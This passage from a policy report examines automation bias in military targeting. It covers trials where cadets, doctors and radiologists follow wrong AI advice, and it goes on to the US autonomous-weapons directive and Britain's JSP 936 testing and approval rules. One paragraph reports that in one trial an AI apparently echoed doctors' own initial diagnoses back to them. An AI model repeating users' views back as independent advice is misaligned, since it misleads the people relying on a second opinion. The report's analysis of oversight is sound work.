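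The researchers tried to deal with this by adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less often. However, the practice scores are a crude measure of skill because they come from only five questions with two possible answers each. The public sample's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, close to the roughly 0.22 expected if everyone had guessed. The scores are therefore mostly noise, and adjusting for them probably leaves much of the real difference in skill unaccounted for.

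The same analysis casts doubt on the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. After accounting for which group people belonged to, it finds that their AI background does not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. If West Point did make the difference, it could be through its general training in making decisions or the habit of taking tests seriously.

Three years also separate the two surveys, and ChatGPT came out in between. The researchers argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. That is reasonable for recognising aircraft, but the experiment also measures how people react to the words "AI algorithm", which may have meant something different to them in 2025. The researchers themselves attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022.

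Neither group had anything at stake, which might make people careless. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and they reversed their identifications when a robot randomly disagreed with them. So more dramatic scenarios may not make people much less deferential, although nobody was in danger in that study either.

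The researchers also interpret the cadets' attention to the word "testing" as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is often sensible in practice, provided the testing was sound. In this experiment, however, the description had no connection with accuracy, so the cadets who heeded it gained nothing.

Trials with doctors show the limits of training more clearly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into three of the six pieces of advice for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage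 points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may have helped, but it did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice.

Professional experience does not prevent over-reliance either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The cadets had no comparable run of good advice. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

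### What a change of interface can do

Designers can also build checks into the interface. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two broad approaches: getting people to weigh the evidence themselves and helping them understand how reliable the system is.

Making people decide before they see the advice follows the first approach. It is a "cognitive forcing function", a deliberate interruption that makes someone stop and think. According to the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews, such interruptions reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who were less inclined to effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective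 ones frustrating or cumbersome. An analyst with forty marks waiting might start entering a token first answer just to see the software's.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues directly tested the effect of seeing an AI's opinion before or after giving one's own. Of the 70 doctors in the trial, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect one of that size. On final diagnoses and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better, by about 9 points. This does not show that seeing the advice first is safe, because the AI alone did better than doctors using conventional resources, so deferring to it usually helped, and the researchers did not plant any errors.

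The trial also found that the check can fail through no fault of the doctor. When doctors answered first, the AI saw their answers before giving its own. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The AI may have been repeating the doctors' ideas back to them. A targeting system that asks the analyst to decide first should therefore hide the analyst's answer from the software, or the two opinions will not be independent.

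Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning from the AI made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect. An explanation would probably help the analyst if it pointed to a launch tube visible in the picture. A fluent paragraph about "patterns consistent with a launcher" gives the analyst nothing to check, and may only make the mark more persuasive.

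Showing the system's confidence has better support from at least one trial. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors advice that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the ratings came from three other language models, not from ChatGPT's own confidence, so they gave the doctors a second opinion as well as a warning. The trial can't separate the two effects. If the gain came from the second opinion, a system that displayed only its own confidence might help much less.

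In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays changed how often participants followed the AI's advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. A designer who measured only the number of overrides could easily mistake a change in that number for better judgement.

### Training people and redesigning institutions

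States have pledged to train the people who use military AI, and there is a reasonable case for it. Someone who has never heard that a model can fail outside its training data is unlikely to check whether it has. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that AI support helps doctors more when it comes with AI-literacy training. But a short course could also produce the confident beginners whom Horowitz and Kahn worry about. RealKM (2025) reports research in which people with greater AI literacy tended to overestimate their own competence when they solved logic problems with AI. An academy should therefore judge its course by testing whether graduates catch errors rather than by asking how confident they feel.

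Training also doesn't change the organisation. Patriot crews learned to trust their software. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that procedures can require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the fault then lies with senior leaders, not the operator's psychology. Gaube and colleagues list reviewers' time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight. An instructor can teach an analyst to study each picture before looking at the software's mark. If this adds 30 seconds to each of forty one-minute reviews, the queue takes an hour instead of 40 minutes, and only a commander can allow the extra time.

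Institutions can also give someone the job of disagreeing. A red team, for example, argues against a plan or tries to break a system. After the Iraq Inquiry, the British Ministry of Defence published a handbook encouraging staff at every level to challenge assumptions. Commanders can ignore a red team that sits too far from the decision, but one that sits too close may come to share their assumptions.

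The evidence for these reforms comes mainly from past failures, not controlled trials. The reforms also suit slow decisions better than fast ones. A red team can question a target list over several days, but it can't help a crew with one minute to identify an incoming missile. The institution has to help that crew beforehand, by choosing the default settings and deciding what the crew practises.

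### What a better military trial would look like

A stronger trial would use serving analysts and operators, including enlisted personnel and mid-career officers. Researchers would first measure how well participants do the task without AI, then randomly assign them to take a course straight away or to wait. Within each group, half could see the software's mark immediately and half only after giving their own answer. The researchers could then separate the effect of training from the effect of the interface, and see whether the two work better together.

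The trial should last long enough for people to get used to the system. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) showed that this is practical. They randomly assigned 62 US military cadets to work with a human or a robot adviser for three months in a realistic command-and-control exercise. The adviser then recommended a choice in a dilemma about soldiers' and civilians' lives. About half the cadets moved towards the recommendation, whether the adviser was a human or a robot. Because the dilemma had no agreed right answer, the researchers could not tell whether the cadets relied on the adviser too much.

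For targets, the researchers would know the right answers. They should make the software wrong rarely, perhaps 5% of the time, and include targets and civilians that it fails to mark. The West Point experiment could not test such errors of omission. Partway through, the researchers could move the exercise to unfamiliar terrain where the software does worse, and see who notices. They should report how often people accept wrong marks and how often they reject right ones, counting only cases where the software contradicts what the person would otherwise have said.

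About 55 analysts in each of two groups would be enough to give such a trial an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of wrong marks accepted. This assumes that each analyst reviews 200 marks, ten of them wrong, and that the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1. Testing the interface at the same time, or whole teams with their commanders, would take more people. The trial should also retest the analysts without warning some months later, because a course that works for only a week would be of little use on a long deployment.

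## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the testing it requires

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense first issued in November 2012, requires senior officials to answer a set of questions before engineers develop an autonomous weapon and again before troops use it. Before the weapon enters service, officials must see evidence that its controls and its crew's training work in realistic conditions. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. It is an internal order, not a law, so the department can rewrite it.

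### Which version applies

The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Horowitz, who worked on it at the Pentagon and later co-wrote the study of West Point cadets, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive's basic approach remained sound.

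On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to finish it and required a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending that summer, and the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret even if the update is published.

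The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks to American troops, and how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

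### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning a person who watches the weapon and can stop it. Patriot in its automatic mode meets the definition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is close to having a human in the loop.

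The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a group as broad as all tanks of a certain model. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original group, the definition does not make clear whether the operator still counts as having selected those targets.

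The classification also depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, as well as what the weapon can do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A drone like this can count as semi-autonomous because of how its users operate it. The directive guards against unnoticed changes in practice by forbidding commanders to use a weapon in an autonomous role that needs senior approval and hasn't received it.

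The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or autonomous systems that are not weapons. It binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that this leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to a 2016 US statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the vagueness is deliberate because the right level depends on the setting. This reasoning has some merit, since a crew defending a base against ballistic missiles cannot deliberate over each one, whereas a team planning a strike on a warehouse often can.

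A commander can therefore satisfy the requirement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without anyone approving each shot. Yet a department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as keeping a human in the loop. The directive does not use that phrase, and a weapon with nobody in the loop can comply with it. A member of Congress who relied on the official's description would expect more human control than the rules guarantee, and training operators would not correct that misunderstanding.

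The directive is more concrete about what the weapon may do after activation. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Testers can check this rule, but they can't measure whether a level of judgement is appropriate until somebody specifies what the operator has to know and how much time the operator needs.

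### Two reviews with three signatures each

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need senior approval before formal development, which usually starts after a preliminary design review, and again before fielding, which means operational use rather than tests or exercises. Three officials must approve each time, so any one of them can stop the weapon.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
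|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | The weapon, its interface and the training have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
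| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a weapon review |
| After fielding | Not a separate item | Someone will monitor for changes in the surroundings, the data and the way units use the weapon |

The second review is the stronger check because officials can ask for results, while at the first they see mostly designs and plans. But by then the department has spent years and a good deal of money on the weapon, which makes it harder to reject. The early review exists partly so that officials can turn down a bad idea before the department spends much on it.

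A working group drawn from across the department, including lawyers and the operational testing office, helps the signatories. This brings in people who did not design the weapon and don't have to sell it. The review is only partly independent, however, because every member works under the defense secretary, who may badly want the weapon in service.

A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The service developing the weapon has to notice the change and submit the weapon for review. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review when a service asks, and the department's purchasing rules must require a written record whenever someone decides that an exemption applies. If a service misclassifies its weapon in good faith, the three officials might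 never review it.

### Exemptions, waivers and what Congress learns

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Autonomous weapons are also exempt if a person supervises them, they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and they target equipment rather than people. Jammers and other weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too.

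Patriot and Aegis appear to fit the exemption for defensive systems. The reasoning for the exemption is sensible, since these weapons often have little time to fire and the armed forces have decades of experience with them. But it removes senior review from a type of weapon known to have killed friendly aircrews. The directive still requires testing and operator training, both of which the Army had done badly with Patriot.

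The deputy defense secretary can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the officials who sign the reviews may request a waiver. The waiver covers the approvals and the list of things the officials must verify. It doesn't cover the separate section that requires testing, so a service would still have to test the weapon. However, the three officials would not have to confirm that the tests were adequate.

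Congress has gradually required the department to disclose more. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The next year's act added regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A December 2025 provision requires notification of waivers and adds legal reviews to the earlier reporting requirement (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, each notice describes the system, the reason for the waiver and how long the department expects it to last.

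Notification lets committee members ask questions about a waiver but not stop it. It also falls short of the transparent reviews and limit on waivers that Human Rights Watch wanted in 2023. The public still knows little about how the process works in practice. DefenseScoop calls the department "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the directive has been applied to. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but no official statement rules it out. Without a count of refusals, or of designs changed because of a review, outsiders can't tell whether the three officials catch problems or mostly approve what the services send them.

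### How operational testing works

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specifications, and engineers do much of it under controlled conditions. Operational testing determines whether typical military users can do the job with the system in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee operational tests from outside the buying programmes, since a poor result threatens a programme manager's budget and schedule.

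The directive requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. The testing office supervises the standards, decides whether the programmes it oversees have met them, and approves test plans for major programmes and any others the department designates. The armed services run the tests. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, a broader category than autonomous weapons.

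A test of the software that marks rocket launchers for an analyst would reproduce the conditions in which the unit will use it. The testers would choose analysts with the usual training rather than the supplier's experts, and give them the usual minute per mark, with the usual forty marks waiting. Launchers would be about as rare as in the field. An opposing team would set out decoys, hide real launchers under netting and interfere with the video link. The directive specifically requires tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures.

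The testers would then score the analyst and the software together. The directive supports this, because its definition of a failure lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the possible causes. If the software marks a crane truck as a launcher and the analyst approves it, the strike counts against the system even if the software has met its specified error rate. Missed launchers and correct marks that the analyst rejects should count too.

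The interface must also be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing clearly which actions they need to take and which the system will take by itself. The battalion director who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 lacked this clarity and did not expect the order to fire a missile. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and must periodically review whether that training teaches operators and commanders the system's limits under realistic conditions.

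Testing continues after fielding. When the software changes, testers must check that the critical safety features still work, using simulation and automated tools where feasible. The testing office can require extra tests for each new "operating state", and a change in how the system moves between states may call for a full operational retest. Patriot's move from standby to ready is one such transition. Using states and transitions to decide when to retest suits rule-based software better than machine learning. Retraining a model on new pictures can change which vehicles it marks without adding a state or transition, so a service that looked only for those changes could miss a large shift in behaviour. The directive's broader duty to monitor the system and retest it when its design or surroundings change has to cover that case.

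### What sixty clean trials can show

Suppose the testers run 60 trials and see no failures. It would be easy for a commander to conclude that the system doesn't fail. If its true failure rate is $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of 60 clean ones is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

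So a system that fails about once in 20 uses could still have passed. When there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take almost 3,000. A single failure in the 60 trials would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

The result also holds only for the conditions in the test. If the testers ran 15 trials each in desert, forest, snow and a city, 15 city trials without a failure would still leave a failure rate there of up to 18% plausible. Pooling all 60 trials gives only the average over that mix of settings, which a unit that fights entirely in cities doesn't face. Sixty passes over the same parked truck also aren't 60 independent trials, since whatever let the software recognise the truck once will probably help every time.

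Counting clean test runs is an impractical way to show that a failure is very rare. To show in advance that Patriot would shoot down no more than two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, testers would have needed roughly 61,000 sorties without such an error. However, tests before the war exposed some of Patriot's misclassifications. Testers can find such weaknesses by creating the situations most likely to confuse a system. A good test report would therefore list the conditions in which the system failed alongside its overall score, and someone would have to pass that list on to the crews.

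If a supplier updates the model every month, the 60 trials apply to a version that the unit no longer uses. Repeating them for each update would take 720 trials a year and still leave a limit of about 5% for each version. Simulation can supply many more trials cheaply, but their results are informative only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real world.

### The 2025 cuts to the testing office

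In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational testing office cut from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He wrote in his memorandum that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions not required by law, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

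Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly. The services' own test organisations would go on running the tests, as Hegseth's supporters could point out, but that may not be enough. In 2006, those who requested the release of new Patriot software mostly disregarded what the Army's own evaluators had found. An outside office can report such findings to the defense secretary and Congress, but with half the staff it has to follow fewer programmes or follow each one less closely.

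It is unclear whether the office has regained any staff since. The order did not reduce its duties under the directive, and the White House's memorandum a year later pushed for faster adoption, which presumably means more systems to test. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days. It gave the task to the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and to the Director of National Intelligence. It doesn't mention the operational testing office. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about securing software, but finding out whether tired analysts approve wrong marks is a different task, which is the testing office's job.

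### Software that only recommends targets

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which could plausibly include the analyst's software. The software recommends targets to the analyst but does not fire at them. Once the analyst approves a mark, a pilot or an artillery crew carries out the strike with an ordinary weapon.

The directive could arguably cover the marking software, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to operators or rank them. If the software were part of a drone's own weapon system, the directive would clearly apply, and the service would have to test it, make its interface understandable and train its users. It would still not need the three signatures, because an operator selects the target. The same software, used in the same way, could therefore face different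 rules depending on whether the department treated it as part of a weapon. Just Security finds it similarly unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Defense Department to extend its policies, including its directive on autonomous weapons, to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force. The new rules would have to cover approval, testing, human involvement and rapid revalidation, among other things. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the wording includes operational planning, target development and the choice of weapons for those targets.

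*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, also proposes a wider definition of an autonomous weapon, but it would do less about the analyst's problem. The definition would include any software that selects targets and directs force without further human intervention. This would cover a program that commanded a group of drones by itself, but not one that waits for an analyst's approval, however hasty.

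### Should the review extend to recommendations?

The directive requires less scrutiny when a human operator "selects" the target. That is reasonable if the analyst studies the picture, consults other sources and regularly rejects bad marks. But if the analyst tends to defer to the software, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did, the software is in effect selecting the targets, and the exemption relies on a safeguard that nobody has measured.

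Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington research organisation, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the department used AI decision support heavily to plan strikes in the 2026 war in Iran. Ordinary planning, he argues, involves many people with different expertise who check each other's work. When software does more of the planning, some of those checks disappear, and the people who remain can't easily see how it reached its plan. This can happen without anyone deciding to remove a check, because the planners who would have objected may no longer be involved.

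The main worry about extending the directive is delay. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, tells the magazine that these systems need legislative oversight, but he also fears controls that constrain AI unnecessarily and do not loosen as it improves. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine. Delay is also a humanitarian concern. If a tool does help analysts tell launchers from crane trucks, they will make more mistakes without it while it awaits approval.

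Breadth is also a problem, because a weather forecast, a digital map and a program that schedules tanker aircraft can all materially influence a strike. If each needed signatures from three senior officials, those officials would either become a bottleneck or start signing without reading. An office with half its former staff would also find it hard to supervise operational tests for every such program.

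These objections weaken the case for the signatures much more than the case for testing the software with ordinary analysts, making its interface clear and training its users. Those three requirements address the way a recommendation system goes wrong, whereas a vice chairman in Washington has no special insight into whether an analyst will spot a crane truck. A sensible extension would apply the three requirements to any software that proposes a particular person, vehicle or building to attack, and would keep senior review for systems whose errors could kill many people before anyone noticed. The House committee's summary calls for "risk-informed" requirements, which leaves room for this. The extension would also need a rule for updates, such as an automated test after every change and a new trial with analysts after large changes or when the unit moves to different terrain.

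It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. That would make the phrase harder for a future secretary to drop, but no clearer. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put robust safeguards into the final act.

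## Britain's rules for dependable AI in defence

Britain already applies its rules for military AI to software that only recommends targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 (for Joint Service Publication), covers nearly all AI in the ministry and the armed forces, whereas the US directive covers only weapons. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance video, tools that propose courses of action to commanders, and language models for human resources. It excludes public search engines, predictive text and common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot, as long as their output is low-risk.

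Because of this breadth, a team can't escape the rules by arguing that its software isn't part of a weapon. But the same document has to cover both missiles and personnel chatbots, so it leaves most thresholds to judgement. It also separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do, and several safeguards against misunderstanding are in the second group, which is recommended but not compulsory. The cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

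### The five principles

JSP 936 puts into practice five principles from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022):

- **Human-centricity:** teams must assess how a system affects people, for good and ill, throughout its life. Those people include civilians and the targets of military action.
- **Responsibility:** it must be clear which people answer for the system's outcomes and how they control it.
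- **Understanding:** the relevant people must "appropriately" understand the system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways to help them.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must act to reduce unexpected biases and harms, including any that appear when the system changes or moves to a new use.
- **Reliability:** the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

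The principle of understanding is the most directly relevant to misuse. A team must identify everyone who deals with the system and work out how much each group needs to know. An operator might need to know which vehicles the software confuses, and a minister might need to know how often operators catch its mistakes. The principle's word "appropriately" is as open-ended as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive, but under the British rules the team must at least write down an answer for each group.

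The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a model reached a particular decision, and relies on testing to establish the system's overall performance and risk. This is reasonable, since a fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. But an overall figure can mislead too when targets are rare, so an operator also has to know how often the marks are right where the drone is flying.

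### Who answers for a system and who approves it

Each main part of the ministry, such as the Army or the agency that buys equipment, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every project must identify its officer, and the head of a medium- or high-risk project must tell that officer about it. Each organisation's board must also send the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance backed by evidence that an auditor could inspect.

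The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes these officers' role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". They do not test or certify systems, and they depend on what project teams tell them. JSP 936 recommends an ethics manager and an independent ethics check for large or risky projects, but doesn't require either.

Every use of AI receives a risk rating, which combines how likely harm is with how serious it would be. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

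| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

The rating's weakness is that it measures the risk that would remain if the safeguards were in place and "working as intended". When the main safeguard is a person checking the output, the rating assumes that the person catches the errors, which is what most needs testing. Suppose an aid makes 50 false marks for every 1,000 objects. If operators reject 90% of them, 5 remain, but if hurried operators reject only half, 25 do. The first figure might justify approval within the Army, while the second might require a decision by the Second Permanent Secretary. Before settling the rating,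 the team should therefore measure how many false marks operators reject.

Outsiders can't work out which rating such an aid would get. The ministry's risk assessment toolkit is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of cards that help project teams discuss AI ethics.

### An aid for drone operators, from proposal to use

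Suppose the Army wants software to mark rocket launchers in drone video. Operators would confirm or reject each mark, and artillery crews would fire at the confirmed targets.

At the start, the team must take legal advice, identify the people the software could affect and assess the ethical risks. AI "in kinetic effects", meaning AI used in physical attacks, merits special attention. The team would have to give the project a rating even if it argued that its software only marks targets. If the risk is serious enough that someone at the top of the ministry must be responsible for it, the team must refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets AI policy. Whoever has to approve the project could refuse it at this point, before the Army has spent much.

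The team then has to produce evidence that the software works. It must analyse the hazards, set performance targets and keep separate data for training, testing and final verification, which a separate team carries out. If a supplier builds the software, the Army must make the supplier demonstrate its competence, and any outside code it uses needs a convincing justification.

JSP 936 notes that developers may need to over-represent rare objects in their data so that the model learns to recognise them. But the verifiers need to report results for a realistic mix of objects, or they will overestimate the share of marks that are correct.

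The verifiers must also try difficult cases, such as launchers under netting, and show that the software behaves safely in conditions it was not designed for. Safe behaviour might mean that it stops marking vehicles when snow covers the ground. If the evidence leaves too much risk, the Army must not adopt the software.

The model must come with a record of its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. For this aid, the record might include warnings that the model often mistakes crane trucks for launchers and that nobody has tested it in forests. Before another unit reuses the model, the person responsible for the risk there must have access to this information. The US Army had such information about Patriot before 2003 but never included it in operator training.

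JSP 936 says it is essential that training helps users judge how much to trust a system, including the commanders who decide when to use it. Training should cover unusual cases when people have to fall back on other ways of working. Staff must be supervised until they are competent, so an instructor could stop an operator who isn't ready from using the software. But the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles when it published the rules, so instructors had no common pass standard. The Army could set one by planting false marks in practice video and requiring operators to catch a set share of them.

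When the software passes from the buying agency to the Army, the Army's senior officer must understand the risk and either accept or refuse it. The Army must then monitor the software's performance and surroundings "at an appropriate rate", and retest both old and new behaviour after each update. If the software starts to behave outside acceptable limits, it must be withdrawn until it has been reviewed at the right level. JSP 936 does not name the person who orders the withdrawal. A unit would need to decide this in advance, or an operator who noticed a run of bad marks might only file a complaint.

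Under Britain's rules, a relevant expert "should" make additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions. These checks are the safeguard closest to a strike, but they are optional. When AI marks targets on video, it would be safer to make the checks compulsory and to give the expert a source of information other than that video.

Monitoring also depends on the supplier. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system can test well and then fail six months into operational use, and finds that contracts do not yet set concrete terms for the duty to monitor. Without such terms, the Army might notice the software getting worse but have no agreed way to make the supplier fix it.

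### The ministry's own account of compliance

By October 2025, 17 defence organisations, from the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had appointed senior officers. *Laying the Groundwork* summarises their first statements. The ministry describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI. Every statement listed the supply of suitably qualified people as a challenge, and the ministry calls it the most significant. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms.

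The ministry nevertheless concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity. That could be true if the organisations short of expertise are using little AI, but the summary lacks the figures needed to check. It omits how many systems received each rating, how many went to senior officials or ministers, and how many the ministry halted. It also refers to recommendations without listing them. There appears to be no public evidence that any particular military system complied with JSP 936, or that the rules ever stopped one. Teams may still be following the rules, and the ministry may hold evidence of this internally. JSP 936 requires the yearly statements but doesn't require the ministry to publish them.

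### The ethics panel

The UK Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, and it had met ten times by October 2025. Minutes in the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024) show that five outside experts attended the May 2024 meeting, four of them academics or researchers affiliated with universities and one from a consultancy. One of the academics also worked for the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. The panel had previously discussed publishing members' conflicts of interest, and officials were to start collecting this information.

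Participants in the discussion warned that ethical risk assessment should not become "a mere tick-box exercise" and that commanders would need more than a basic training package. They also considered urgent purchases, in which the armed forces buy equipment quickly for a current operation. According to the minutes, it is "questionable" to trade robustness and reliability for speed.

That tension has probably grown since. In the UK Government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the ministry announced a taskforce to get AI to the front line faster. In May, the trade body techUK (2026) wrote that governance was evolving, but "not at the same pace" as the use of AI in defence.

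The panel can give the ministry independent advice, but it doesn't approve projects. The Second Permanent Secretary, who opened the May 2024 meeting, also receives the yearly statements and decides on the riskiest projects, and the panel can't block those decisions by withholding approval.

### Parliament and the auditors

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons concluded that the ministry's claim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality", according to *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) by the campaign group Drone Wars. The committee recommended training to give operators the confidence and ability to override an autonomous weapon.

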